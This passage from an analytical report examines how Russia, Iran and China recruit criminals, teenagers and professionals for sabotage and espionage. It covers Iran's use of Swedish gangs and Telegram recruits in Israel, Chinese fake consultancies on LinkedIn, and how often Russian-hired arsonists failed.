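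Russia has not let OHCHR's monitors into the territory it controls, so they cannot interview teenagers detained there as they did in Ukraine. The best independent figure comes from OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, reported by the Financial Times and cited by Dziennik.pl. Russia detained at least 134 people for arson connected with the war between February 2022 and November 2024. Fifty of them, or 37 percent, were minors, a higher share than the SBU reports for Ukraine. The count does not show how many had a Ukrainian handler, and some may have set fires on their own in protest against the war.

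## How does Iran use criminal gangs and online recruits?

Western and Israeli officials accuse Iran of hiring attackers and spies in two ways. In Europe, they say, its services make a deal with a gang leader, who finds people to do the work. In Israel, handlers message ordinary people on Telegram and pay them for small tasks that become more serious. Gangs can supply weapons and people willing to shoot, while online recruits have mostly taken photographs, sprayed graffiti and burned cars. The two methods overlap, since a gang leader may also hire teenagers online.

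### Why Iran turned to criminals

Iran probably turned to criminals more often because a bombing plot failed, whereas Russia hires strangers partly because its spies were expelled. In 2018 the authorities foiled an Iranian plot to set off a bomb outside Paris, and a court convicted an Iranian diplomat for his role. Levitt (2024) argues in *Iranian External Operations in Europe* that Iran has since used criminals more often to distance itself from its attacks. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, has also seen Iranian services turn "more systematically" to criminals.

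Levitt's dataset contains 218 Iranian plots since 1979, including killings, kidnappings and surveillance. Of these, 102 took place in Europe, 54 of them between 2021 and 2024. Criminals took part in 16 of the 54, including seven of the ten plots against Israelis and four of the seven against Jews, but only six of the 34 against Iranian dissidents. One plot seems to fall into two of these categories. Iran may have its own agents among exiles and so need gangs less there, but there are too few plots to establish this.

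The Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom (2026) reports a similar pattern. Agents trained in Iran and sent from Tehran carried out more than half of the attacks it describes. Other proxies carried out 55 and recruited criminals carried out 22, though attacks by criminals are becoming more frequent.

### Foxtrot and Rumba

Foxtrot is a Swedish drug network known for shootings and contract killings. Its leader, Rawa Majid, is a Swedish citizen of Kurdish origin who fled to Iran. The terrorism researcher Magnus Ranstorp told Israel Hayom that the Revolutionary Guards then gave Majid a choice between working for them and going to prison.

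The Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter reported a similar ultimatum in May 2024, based on documents from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. According to IELR Blog's *Swedish Security Service Alleges Iran Exploited Criminal Networks* (2024), Mossad also claimed in the documents that Iran had recruited Ismail Abdo, who leads Rumba, a gang at war with Foxtrot.

The Swedish Security Service said in *Iran is using criminal networks in Sweden* (2024) that it had thwarted several planned attacks linked to Iranian security services, and that some of them involved criminal networks. It did not name a gang. Iran's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to a Reuters request for comment, according to VOA.

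The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Swedish Gang and Leader Serving Iranian Regime* accuses the Foxtrot gang of organising an attack on the Israeli embassy in Stockholm in January 2024 on Iran's behalf. It says Foxtrot's leader, Majid, worked with Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security, whereas the other account links him to the Revolutionary Guards, a separate body. He may have worked for both, or one of the accounts is wrong. The Treasury published little evidence that outsiders could check.

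The embassy attacks were feeble for a gang with Foxtrot's reputation. The grenade in Stockholm did not explode. In May 2024, according to Levitt, a Foxtrot member threw two airsoft grenades, which are made for a combat game, at the Israeli embassy in Brussels. Attacks on Israel's embassies in Sweden and Denmark that October caused only minor damage, and Kurdistan24's *US Sanctions 'Swedish Gang and Leader Serving Iranian Regime'* reports that the authorities linked them to Foxtrot and Iran. Swedish police also detained a 14-year-old, whom Levitt connects to Rumba, after a shooting outside the Stockholm embassy.

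Perhaps Iran wanted to frighten people rather than kill them, but Majid's way of hiring offers another explanation. Ranstorp says that Majid and his men post targets in encrypted groups with a price for each, "almost like a public billboard." Advertising like this attracts whoever is willing, much as the "Privet Bot" account did for Russia. The Treasury says Foxtrot routinely uses teenagers, and Iran International's *Sweden warns of increasing security threats from Iran* reports that, according to the Swedish service, the criminals involved in 2024 were notably younger than before.

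### Fugitives and smugglers

Iran has allegedly made similar arrangements with criminals from other countries. Levitt writes that the Revolutionary Guards hired Ramin Yektaparast, a German-Iranian fugitive and boss in the Hells Angels biker gang, to organise attacks on synagogues in the German cities of Bochum and Essen. Der Spiegel reported that Umit B., a drug trafficker from the Lyon area, may hide in Iran in return for helping to plan attacks on Jews and Israelis. One French criminal admitted after his arrest to receiving €1,000 to photograph a target's home in Munich.

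The US Treasury says Iranian security forces protect Naji Zindashti, a drug trafficker whose network it accuses of killing and kidnapping Iran's critics in several countries. Sheltering such men requires little of Iran, and because it can imprison them, it has more control over them than a handler on Telegram has over a stranger. But Iran's involvement is harder to deny when a wanted trafficker lives there openly.

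Some criminals work for Iran for years. In 2022 the Revolutionary Guards hired a people smuggler, known by the false name "Ismail", to kill two presenters at Iran International, a Persian-language news channel in London. He had worked with Iranian intelligence since 2016. The plot failed, and London police warned one presenter of "imminent, credible, and significant" threats.

US prosecutors described a similar method in 2024, when they charged a Pakistani man with plotting to recruit criminals to assassinate prominent American officials. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, called the plot "straight out of the Iranian playbook."

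In Britain, MI5's Ken McCallum said in October 2025 that the agency had tracked more than 20 potentially lethal Iran-backed plots in a year, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. A year earlier, he had reported 20 over almost three years. If both counts covered the same kinds of plots, the annual rate more than doubled.

### Did Russia subcontract work to Iran?

ICCT hypothesises that there have been few Russian incidents in Scandinavia because Iran lent Foxtrot's services to Moscow to win favour. The evidence for this is thin. Subcontracting would change who carried out the attacks, but the attacks would still happen. If Foxtrot had been working for Russia, we would expect fires at Scandinavian companies that supply Ukraine, with gang members as suspects. The known attacks that officials link to Foxtrot and Iran hit Israeli embassies, which Iran has its own reasons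 to attack.

### First tasks in Israel

Iranian handlers used to spend much longer on each Israeli recruit. In 2021 or 2022, Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, accused an Iranian of posing as a Jew on Facebook to recruit women who had emigrated from Iran. DW reports that he stayed in touch with some of them on WhatsApp for several years.

Since 2024, Iran's online recruitment has been closer to mass mailing. Meir Goren, a chief inspector in the national crime unit, says in Ynet's *Dozens of Israelis accused of spying for Iran, but only one jailed* that handlers send hundreds of messages until someone replies. Ynet's *How Iran built a spy ring in Israel*, which relays a Guardian investigation of court documents, cites one message from a supposed news agency offering to buy information about the war. A link led to Telegram, where the handler sometimes used a Hebrew name.

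The first job might be almost meaningless. One man received nearly $1,000 to check whether a black bag was buried in a park. He found no bag and sent a video to prove it. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026), summarising a Haaretz investigation, mentions a young man whose handler told him to buy a packet of cigarettes and photograph it. These look like the trial tasks that Russia's handlers also set.

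Other errands seem to support recruits who never meet each other. Haifa prosecutors accuse Mohammed Khalaf, a 25-year-old security guard, of working for a handler called "Martin", who had advertised delivery work in a Telegram group in August 2026. Lebanon24, relaying Euronews, reports that Martin sent him $50 in Bitcoin to win his trust. Khalaf then allegedly collected a phone hidden near a tree and later hid an envelope of cash at a petrol station. Other defendants also hid or buried money. If other recruits collect the money, the handler can supply people inside Israel without an officer there.

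The sums in the court cases vary widely:

| Recruit or defendant | Task | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Man in the Guardian's report | Looking for a buried bag | Nearly $1,000 |
| The same man | Photographing a scientist's car | $709 |
| The same man | Killing the scientist and his family | $60,000 offered |
| Mohammed Khalaf | Collecting a phone and filming the place | 1,050 shekels |
| Unnamed defendant | Filming missile damage | 100 shekels (about $27) a video |
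| Alexander Granovsky | Some of nine car fires | €900 |
| Soldier charged in October 2026 | Travelling to Iran | $200,000 offered |

Riskier tasks did not consistently pay more. Looking for a bag earned more than some arson did, perhaps because the first payment is meant to convince recruits that they will be paid. Haaretz found that nearly all recruits received a few hundred dollars at most. The largest figures in the table are offers, not confirmed payments.

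### From graffiti to killing

Granovsky's case shows how quickly a handler can move a recruit to serious crimes. According to Ynet's *Cash for chaos*, he was in contact with an Iranian-linked operative from late November 2024 until his arrest on 15 December. He first painted slogans against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu for hundreds of shekels. He then burned nine vehicles and photographed the neighbourhood of Benny Gantz, a former head of the armed forces. When the handler told him to buy a pistol, Granovsky said he would not kill or wound anyone but might shoot at houses.

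He was also unreliable. At a guarded power station, he asked for more money and left when he did not get it. He said he could not make firebombs because the handler's instructional video was in Ukrainian. The video may have been made for recruits in Ukraine, but the handler could also have found it online, so it is weak evidence of Russian help.

Granovsky's lawyers said he was a drug addict with mental health problems who needed money. In September 2026 a court approved a plea agreement for 13½ years in prison.

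Elimelech Stern, a 21-year-old religious student and father of two, followed similar instructions from a Telegram profile named "Anna Elena". The jobs included hanging posters and delivering packages containing severed animal heads or knives and threatening messages. He refused to burn a forest or commit murder. His lawyer said he did not carry out the acts himself and refused once he understood the harm. The Jerusalem Post reported that prosecutors asked for seven years in prison and the court sentenced him to three.

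According to the indictment, the man who had looked for the bag also agreed to kill a nuclear scientist at the Weizmann Institute, near Tel Aviv, and hired four men to help. On 15 September 2024 they drove there, found a guard at the entrance and left. The next day he went back and photographed the scientist's car, but he later refused to plant a tracking device on it.

Convictions two years later make the attempt look less threatening. In September 2026 four men from the Beit Safafa neighbourhood of Jerusalem pleaded guilty in what appears to be a case about the same trip. Two of them had gone along to the institute and learned there that the visit was a job for an Iranian operative. One asked only afterwards why they had filmed the entrance. The court convicted them of failing to prevent a terrorist act, a lesser offence than trying to commit one. The alleged main intermediary is still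 on trial.

Another of the four, Mohammed Taha, helped fake an attack by filming a stun grenade going off at an empty house in a West Bank village. The Times of Israel's *Man sentenced to 13.5 years in jail for Iran espionage* reports that the Iranian agent received the film as proof of an attack on a Jewish home. According to Ynet's *Israelis face espionage charges of spying for Iran, in court indictment*, a defendant in another case passed off pictures from a news programme as his own. One of the two men in that report denied all charges through his lawyer. Handlers in Iran have trouble spotting such tricks because they depend on the images recruits send them.

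The Guardian suggested that photographs from recruits may have helped Iran hit the Weizmann Institute with a missile in June 2025. Iran probably didn't need recruits to find a famous research campus, but their pictures may have helped it choose a building. Iran International reports a more convincing use for recruits, described by the Shin Bet, in which Iranian hackers send fake video-call links to collect home addresses that they can pass on to people in Israel.

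### Recruits whom Iran wanted to keep

Handlers seem to value some recruits enough to want to meet them in person. Moti Maman, from Ashkelon, met intelligence officers in Iran. Ynet's *Spies among us* reports that they discussed killing Netanyahu and that Maman told them security was too tight. He received several thousand dollars and asked for a million, according to Israel National News. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

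The soldier charged in October 2026 had been in contact with Iran for about a year. Fabian reports in *IDF soldier charged over spying for Iran in exchange for cryptocurrency* that he is accused of sending details of military bases, call-ups and his unit's activities. Prosecutors say he also gave the handler information about his comrades, knowing that the handler would try to recruit them, and told him about a Telegram group for young people about to enlist. A soldier like this is far more valuable to Iran than another vandal and should not be described as disposable.

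### How many people, and what did they know?

The Shin Bet reported a 400 percent rise in people detained in 2024, cited by Iran International, and a 400 percent rise in Iranian plots to use Israelis as spies in 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Iran probably tried more often, and better detection may have added to the count, but prosecutors indicted 27 Israelis in 2024 and 25 Israelis and foreign residents in 2025.

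By October 2026 Israel had arrested nearly 100 people in two years on suspicion of working for Iran, according to the Israeli news site Mako (2026). They included Jews and Arabs, religious students, soldiers, a 72-year-old man and a 13-year-old boy. Courts had sentenced only eight. Detainees complain of inhuman conditions, which the prison service calls slander. Mako also reports 197 indictments since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but that total covers Israelis accused of working for any enemy.

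Police and journalists disagree about what the recruits knew. Goren says that in 99 percent of cases suspects know they are dealing with Iran. Haaretz called most of them "clueless" and found that they thought they were answering genuine job offers. Both descriptions may fit the same person at different times. Prosecutors say Khalaf kept working after he strongly suspected that his employer was hostile to Israel. Granovsky would probably have noticed the connection to Iran, since he painted an Iranian web address on walls and "Children of Ruhollah", an apparent reference to Ayatollah Khomeini, on some of the cars.

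Almost all of the recruits wanted money. UA.News' *Man in Israel charged with passing data to Iranian agents* describes a partial exception, Wisam Awad, 50, who prosecutors say looked for Iranian groups on Telegram and offered his services. They say he acted for money and in revenge for Gaza, but the indictment mentions no payment.

### Gangs and online recruits compared

| | Gang contracting | Individual online recruitment |
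|---|---|---|
| Skill | Access to guns and grenades, though the attackers may be teenagers | Photography, graffiti and arson; several refused to kill |
| Cost | Refuge for the leader, plus a fee; few fees are public | Often a few hundred dollars, but many messages and much supervision |
| Secrecy | Attackers may know only the gang, but the leader knows the sponsor | The handler hides behind a false name, but the recruit's phone holds the messages |
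| Control | Strong over a leader in Iran, weak over the people he hires | Direct instructions, but recruits refuse, haggle and fake evidence |

When Iran hires a gang, it doesn't have to persuade strangers one at a time. Hans-Jakob Schindler of the Counter Extremism Project told The National (2026) that paying criminals takes no preparation and adds "another layer of deniability." But Iran then depends on what the gang leader thinks a job is worth. Online recruits suit spying because a handler can test each person and gradually give them more serious tasks. Gangs are better suited to violence, although the embassy attacks suggest that a gang won't necessarily supply a competent attacker.

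### The attacks of 2026

In March 2026, while Iran was at war with Israel and the United States, a new group called Harakat Ashab al-Yamin al-Islamiyah (HAYI), or the Islamic Movement of the Companions of the Right, began claiming attacks in Europe. A CNN report carried by Egypt Independent lists claims in the Netherlands, Belgium, France and Britain, including explosions at a synagogue in Rotterdam and a Jewish school in Amsterdam. In London, arsonists burned four ambulances belonging to a Jewish charity.

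The suspects seem to have been hired much as Israel's were. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, says the recruits were mostly local youths with records of petty crime, whom the group found on Snapchat and Telegram and offered modest sums. The Dutch justice minister said the Rotterdam suspects had most likely been recruited. After an attack on a French branch of an American bank, a suspect reportedly said that someone online had paid him €600. The National's *Iran 'builds European terror network' to attack Jewish targets* (2026) reports that Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, told parliament there was a "distinction" between the plotters and the recruits.

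New Lines Magazine describes a similar pattern in Canada, where young people hired online by anonymous recruiters shot at Jewish and American targets. The magazine doesn't name a sponsor.

It is less certain who was paying in Europe. The National reports that HAYI is believed to be a front for an Iraqi Shiite militia that supports Iran, but HAYI's statements contained spelling mistakes in Arabic and wording that Iran-backed groups do not normally use. Small Wars Journal's *How Iran Is Outsourcing Violence* (2026) noted in April that officials had not attributed the London fire to Iran. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, argues that Iran has a motive, because attacks in Europe are less likely to bring heavy retaliation than direct attacks on American or Israeli targets.

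The Washington Institute calls HAYI an Iranian proxy partly because its methods resemble Iran's earlier outsourcing to criminals. That argument is weaker now that other states hire the same kinds of people through the same apps. French authorities have linked vandalism at Jewish sites around Paris to Russia, so a Jewish target and a teenager paid over Telegram are no longer enough to show that Iran was responsible. Investigators would need to trace the money or the person giving the orders.

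## How do fake job offers recruit people to spy?

Iranian handlers messaged hundreds of Israelis and waited for replies. Western security services say that Chinese intelligence is more selective and advertises report-writing jobs for people who have worked in government, the armed forces or defence companies. The first reports can be harmless, and the recruit may believe for a long time that the client is an ordinary company. China rejects the accusations.

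### From a job advert to non-public information

Wired-Gov's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) reports that the FBI, MI5 and their counterparts in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, who form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, described this use of fake job offers in a joint bulletin on 3 June 2026. They attributed it to China's military intelligence services. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* reproduces the text and adds Canadian advice.

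The recruiter poses as an employee of a consultancy, think tank or recruitment firm that claims to be based outside China. He advertises for foreign policy or defence analysts on LinkedIn or on freelance sites such as Upwork. He ranks the CVs by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. In a video interview, he may ask applicants about their contacts in government or, if they are soldiers, about their unit and home base.

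Next, the recruiter asks for a trial report, for example on international trade or China's relations with another country. He then says the client needs more privileged information for further reports, and at some point he moves the conversation to an encrypted app. According to the Canadian advice, he may also invite the recruit to a meeting abroad and introduce "clients" who are really intelligence officers. Recruits receive between a few hundred and several thousand dollars a report, often from the account of someone they have never met.

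The trial report serves much the same purpose as a saboteur's trial task, but writing about trade policy from public sources is normally legal. Roman Lavrynovych was already breaking the law when he painted graffiti for El Money. An analyst may never reach an obvious point at which to refuse, because each report only has to be a little more revealing than the last. The handler can read the report, so he doesn't need a video as proof, but he can't easily check what it says. An applicant could rewrite news articles and credit them to an "insider".

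By the time the recruiter asks for something non-public, the recruit has taken money from a stranger and may not have told their employer. The Five Eyes agencies say that people have lost their jobs and security clearances this way, so a recruit can feel trapped without any threat from the recruiter. According to the Canadian advice, recruiters may hide whom they work for to preserve the recruit's own "plausible deniability". Deniability protects the sponsor in the sabotage cases, but here it also lets recruits tell themselves that they work for a consultancy.

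### Dickson Yeo

Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean also known as Dickson Yeo, recruited Americans for Chinese intelligence and pleaded guilty in the United States in July 2020. The Justice Department's *Statement of Offense* contains the facts he and prosecutors agreed on.

Yeo began as a recruit himself. In 2015, while studying for a doctorate in public policy, he gave a talk in Beijing about politics in Southeast Asia. People who claimed to represent Chinese think tanks then offered him money for political reports, and he came to realize that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. He refused to sign a contract with the Chinese armed forces but kept working for his contacts. They wanted non-public information, which they called "scuttlebutt", first about Southeast Asia and later about the United States.

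One operative met him about 20 times and another about 25 times, in various parts of China. Officials regularly took him out of the customs queue when he arrived, and an operative told him this was to conceal his identity.

In 2018 an operative told Yeo to create a fake consultancy and advertise jobs. He gave it the name of a prominent American firm and received more than 400 CVs. The widely quoted figure that 90 percent came from US military and government personnel with security clearances is Yeo's own. He passed on the CVs he thought would interest his contacts. He also searched a professional networking site, which began to suggest more people like those he had contacted. He checked the suggestions almost every day and later told investigators that it felt almost like an addiction.

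The operatives advised him to find out whether people were unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children. The statement describes three Americans he recruited:

| Recruit | How Yeo found him | What he confided | What he provided | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian working on the F-35B fighter for the US Air Force | Networking site, about 2015 | Money troubles | A report, and information about Japan buying the F-35 | Not stated |
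| US Army officer at the Pentagon | Answered the fake advert | Trauma from serving in Afghanistan | A report on how a US withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China | $2,000 or more |
| State Department employee | Networking site, 2018 or 2019 | Money troubles and unhappiness at work | A report on a serving cabinet member | $1,000 or $2,000 |

Of the three, only the officer had answered the advert, though the statement may not list everyone Yeo recruited. Yeo told the officer that the reports were for clients in Korea and other Asian countries. The State Department employee feared losing his pension if his superiors found out. The statement mentions no threats by Yeo.

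An operative offered Yeo more money if he could turn the Army officer into "a permanent conduit of information". Yeo had already met the officer several times in the United States. In November 2019 he flew back, planning to tell the officer that he worked for the Chinese government and to ask for classified material. Law enforcement stopped him at the airport and eventually arrested him. The request would have come roughly one to two years after the job advert.

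Yeo received 14 months in prison for acting as a foreign agent without notifying the US attorney general, according to the Justice Department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*. In that statement, the department doesn't accuse him of obtaining classified material. Yeo told the judge he was "sympathetic to China's position" but had not meant to harm anyone (The Tribune's *Singapore man sentenced to prison for spying for China in US*).

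Courts can punish a source with access to secrets much more severely. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, received a 20-year sentence in 2019 for conspiring to send US defence secrets to China, according to Kyabram Free Press' *FBI seizes websites tied to alleged China intelligence*. A Chinese national posing as a headhunter had contacted him on LinkedIn.

### How many people have Chinese recruiters approached?

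A 2025 memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, reports that German intelligence said in 2017 that China had used LinkedIn to target at least 10,000 Germans. It also reports that French intelligence said in 2019 that Chinese operatives had tried to contact more than 4,000 French citizens on LinkedIn and other networks. In October 2023, MI5 chief Ken McCallum said Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online, according to The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale*.

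The University of Portsmouth quoted an earlier MI5 figure of more than 10,000 disguised approaches on professional networking sites. That figure covered foreign spies in general, so we can't conclude from the two MI5 figures that Chinese approaches doubled.

All these figures count approaches, including messages that people ignored. They don't show how many people wrote a report, let alone gave away a secret. FDD quoted William Evanina, a former head of US counterintelligence, as saying that it is more efficient to send friend requests from China to thousands of people than to send a spy after one. That efficiency explains the high numbers, since a service can fail almost every time and still find the method worthwhile.

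In November 2025 MI5 sent Parliament an alert that named two LinkedIn profiles, Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen. The Speaker of the House of Commons, Lindsay Hoyle, told MPs that Chinese nationals were conducting "outreach at scale" for China's Ministry of State Security and wanted to begin building long-term relationships (SecurityWeek). Economists, think tank consultants and government officials had received similar approaches, according to PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "pure fabrication and malicious slander".

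The two profiles apparently belonged to real headhunters working for Chinese intelligence officials (The Nightly's *UK spy agency MI5 warns MPs over Chinese recruitment ‘headhunters’ using LinkedIn*). If so, checking that the recruiters existed would not have exposed them. According to the Cypriot news site Philenews, Simon Whelband, a researcher for the Conservative MP Neil O'Brien, said one of them had sent him a job offer in poor English. O'Brien thought a younger person might have believed the offer was genuine.

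### Firms that copied a roofing company

On 6 February 2025, soon after the Trump administration began mass layoffs of federal staff, an advert on the classifieds site Craigslist offered "Job Opportunities for Recently Laid-Off U.S. Government Employees". The advert led to Wavemax Innov, supposedly a research organisation in Singapore. FDD found that its website used text from the website of RAND, an American research institute, and appeared to be partly copied from that of a roofing company in New Jersey.

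FDD connected Wavemax to three other apparently fake firms and to Smiao Intelligence, a real Chinese internet company. A server owned by the Chinese company Tencent hosted the websites of all five and no others. Four of the five shared a security certificate, and an error message on one of the apparently fake firms' sites revealed a database table with "smiao" in its name. Another firm, RiverMerge Strategies, listed invented clients with sample logos taken from social media.

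This is good evidence that one operator in China built the sites, but much weaker evidence that the operator worked for an intelligence service. FDD says only that this is "likely". The adverts sought people with government experience and, in one case, recruiters with good contacts in Washington. That fits spying, but it could also fit a private company that sells information to several customers. Little public information exists about the firms, according to *Secretive Chinese firms target laid-off US government workers for recruitment*, Firstpost's report on a Reuters investigation.

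In September 2025, FDD (2025) described a second network, which included a firm called Foresight and Strategy. The firm had advertised for a remote analyst with at least three years' experience in policy research. Government Executive's *Suspected Chinese operation aims to recruit former feds with job postings* (2025) reported that it offered more than $8,500 a month. The researchers could not definitively link the sites to the Chinese government or measure their success (CyberMaterial's *Former Feds Targeted By Chinese Jobs*). China's embassy in Washington objected to accusations of "so-called 'spy risks' without factual basis".

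### The websites seized in 2026

On 10 June 2026, the FBI seized 13 websites of fake consultancies and non-profit groups. The Justice Department says the operators created the sites from November 2023 onward. They used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, and they had recruits sign contracts and confidentiality agreements and pressed them for "insider" information. They paid through accounts in fictitious names and sometimes in cryptocurrency.

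Prosecutors said the companies had persuaded US officials to sell sensitive government information, according to Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026). It is unclear whether any of the information was classified, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KION.

Officials were more certain about China's role in their press statements than in court. The head of the FBI's counterintelligence division spoke of "the lengths the Chinese government's intelligence services will go to". In the sworn statement supporting the seizures, the FBI said it believed that the operators, all of them overseas, had acted "wittingly or unwittingly" for the Chinese government. The operators deny that any foreign government was involved. The Justice Department named no defendants when it announced the seizures. The Five Eyes agencies say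 cases of this kind have led to prosecutions, but their bulletin names none. Outlook India's *How China Is Allegedly Using LinkedIn & Others To Recruit Government Insiders* reports that China's embassy in London dismissed the bulletin as "purely false".

FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) describes another network of consulting websites, all registered that year, which researchers found less than a month after the seizures. Max Lesser of FDD had identified more than 100 similar domains in November 2025, and many were still active months later, according to NDTV's *Chinese Spies Using Fake Jobs On LinkedIn To Get US Government Information*. "Those 13 domains are just the tip of the iceberg," he told CNN, which interviewed 12 people whom the suspected recruiters had approached. However, one operator may run dozens of domains, so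 the number of domains doesn't show how many operators there are.

The messages recruiters use to approach people also take little effort to produce. According to a February 2026 report by ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, people linked to a supposed consultancy called Nimbus Hub used ChatGPT to create a "social-engineering playbook" for writing flattering, personalised messages (cited in FDD, 2026).

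### Which of these recruits are disposable?

Almost any adult with petrol and a phone can burn a warehouse, so a sponsor who loses one arsonist can hire another. A Pentagon officer may be harder to replace because the next applicant may not have the same access, so Yeo's contacts wanted a permanent source and were prepared to wait. The recruiter behind Privet Bot did not wait, but recruiting for sabotage can also be slow. Lavrynovych exchanged messages with El Money for seven months before the fires.

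Yeo paid $1,000 to $2,000 or more for a report, about as much as some of Russia's saboteurs received. But a sponsor has more reason to pay an analyst, who might otherwise stop writing reports, than an arsonist who has already set the fire.

People who write trial reports but turn out to have no useful access are disposable. Holden Triplett, a former counterintelligence director at the US National Security Council, told CNN that even careful people could unknowingly reveal useful details. A sponsor can combine many such reports, so no single writer matters much. In late 2025 suspected Chinese operatives offered a former senior State Department officer money for an assessment of US policy priorities in Venezuela. The officer told the press instead, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese spies targeted former State official for Venezuela research* (2026). The sponsor probably lost little,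 because journalists had already exposed the sham company involved.

Some recruits also bear the legal risk without knowing whom they work for, while the officer who ordered the reports can stay in China. Lesser (2026) warns that these recruits may believe the recruiter is a real consultant.

Yeo is harder to call disposable. His contacts worked with him for four or five years and hid his visits to China. Yet they let him live in the Washington area for about six months in 2019, without diplomatic protection, to look for sources. His arrest probably harmed them more than a Telegram recruit's would have, because he had met them dozens of times and could describe how they assigned work. He had noticed that all his contacts sometimes gave him the same question, and concluded that a central authority in Beijing was sending it out.

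## How often did recruits do what they were paid to do?

Yeo's contacts could judge his work by reading the reports he sent. A recruit who starts a fire is harder to judge, because the fire can succeed in four ways. The recruit may do what the handler asked, the target may suffer the intended damage, the public may hear about it, and the attack may serve the sponsor's wider aim, such as weakening support for Ukraine.

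An attack can succeed by one measure but not by another. The Leyton fire did serious damage, but Earl told Reeves that it had not met Wagner's standards. El Money complained about a fire at a London house because no newspaper had covered it.

The success rate of the four parcels sent from Vilnius in July 2024 depends on what is measured. Lithuanian prosecutors say the recruit posted all four as planned, but only three ignited. One caught fire at Leipzig airport, one in a lorry in Poland and one in a warehouse in Birmingham, while a defect stopped the fourth. Kauno diena's *Nagrinėjant padegamųjų siuntų bylą teisme bus peržiūrimi vaizdo įrašai* gives the damage alleged in the indictment as nearly €400,000 in Britain, €126,000 in Germany and almost €62,000 in Poland. Western officials suspected that the parcels were a trial for attacks on flights to North America. If so, the sponsor cared most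 about what it learned, which outsiders cannot measure. All five men on trial in Vilnius deny guilt, according to TV3's *Vilniaus apygardos teisme*.

It is hardest to assess whether the campaign achieves its wider aim. Western officials say Russia wants to deprive Kyiv of support and divide Europeans, according to an Associated Press report carried by Insurance Journal (2025). Many other things affect support for Ukraine, so counting fires cannot show whether the campaign weakened it. Another Associated Press report, carried by Taipei Times (2025), suggests that Moscow gains even from failed plots, because they tie up police and intelligence officers. The argument has some merit, but it would count almost any plot the police discover as a success for Russia, so it does not help measure how reliable the recruits are.

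### Two attempts in Šiauliai

Lithuanian prosecutors say a group working for the GRU tried twice in less than a week in September 2024 to burn equipment at TVC Solutions, a company in Šiauliai, northern Lithuania. The targets were mobile stations for analysing radio signals, worth up to €1.5 million and meant for Ukraine's armed forces. The attempts caused no damage, but Russia's supporters still got publicity from them.

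According to the indictment, as reported in Lrytas' *Organizuotos teroristinės grupės byloje apklaustas pirmas kaltinamasis* (2026), members of the group came to Lithuania to scout the company several weeks before the first attempt. A Spanish citizen and a man with Spanish and Colombian citizenship then arrived to set the fire. On the night of 17 September they brought what they needed to the site, but fled when passers-by appeared. Latvian officers detained them in Riga the same day.

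The organisers sent replacements. A Russian and a Belarusian travelled from Spain, and on 22 September they poured out a flammable liquid, lit it and left, believing they had succeeded, but the equipment did not catch fire. Saulius Briginas, deputy head of Lithuania's criminal police bureau, later said that the men's materials and method had posed no serious threat to the equipment, according to LRT's *Lithuania charges six suspects with ‘terrorism’ for targeting Ukraine military aid* (2026).

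The next day a Cuban woman arrived from Russia to assess the damage. Police say she passed on what she found, and they arrested her before she could leave the country. Prosecutors believe a Colombian living in Spain acted as intermediary and arranged the money. Spain handed him over in May 2025. Lithuania is still seeking three Cuban citizens it believes are in Russia.

Pro-Kremlin channels nevertheless reported a major fire that had destroyed equipment for Ukraine. Some on Telegram credited pro-Russian Ukrainian partisans, and others credited local antifascists or opponents of militarism. Artūras Urbelis, the chief prosecutor for organised crime, told reporters that such coordinated messages about a crime that never happened pointed to Russian intelligence. The messages suggest that someone had prepared the story in advance, but the channels could also have repeated the arsonists' mistaken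 belief that the equipment had burned. The evidence would be stronger if the channels published the story after the Cuban woman reported that nothing had burned.

The first pair gave up, and the second did roughly what their organisers had asked. Neither pair caused any damage, yet the propaganda went ahead as if both had done their work perfectly. Urbelis says it was meant to suggest that part of Lithuanian society opposes aid to Ukraine. It is not known whether the propaganda persuaded anyone.

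The trial opened behind closed doors in April 2026, and all six defendants denied guilt, according to LRT's *Lithuanian court hears terrorism case over arson plot targeting Ukraine-bound equipment* (2026). One of them changed his position in May and described the events to the court. In July the judges extended the detention of all six and adjourned the case until 1 September (Lrytas' *Šiaulių teismas pratęsė suėmimas visiems dėl nepavykusio teroro išpuolio kaltinamiems užsieniečiams* (2026)).

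Lithuanian officials say the same group attempted similar attacks in Poland, Romania and the Czech Republic, according to Reuters' *Russia was behind attempted 2024 arson attack, Lithuania says* (2026). Euronews reported that the Czech incidents include an attempt to burn buses in Prague. The Prague attempt is probably the case Richterova uses to show how little recruits know about their targets.

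### How recruits fail

Recruits fail in several ways, and a handler who depends on messages and film cannot always tell that they have failed.

| Failure | Example | What the handler could see |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Alexander Granovsky left a guarded Israeli power station when he did not get more money | A refusal |
| Faked proof | Mohammed Taha helped film a stun grenade going off at an empty house | An attack on a Jewish home |
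| Bungled execution | The second pair in Šiauliai lit a fire that did not burn the equipment | Possibly a success, until the Cuban woman reported |
| Acting early | Earl's men burned the Leyton warehouse before his handler had approved it | A real fire at the wrong time |
| Informing the authorities | "Anna" in Vilnius told her sister about the detonators | A returned bag, with harmless objects inside |

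The organisers in Šiauliai may have sent someone to inspect the damage because they did not trust what the arsonists told them. They lost another member of the group by doing so.

Clear cases of recruits attacking the wrong target are harder to find. Handlers sometimes let the recruit choose, as the Privet Bot recruiter did, and then almost any target is acceptable. Even a village club in the Odesa region was enough for one handler who, prosecutors say, wanted footage.

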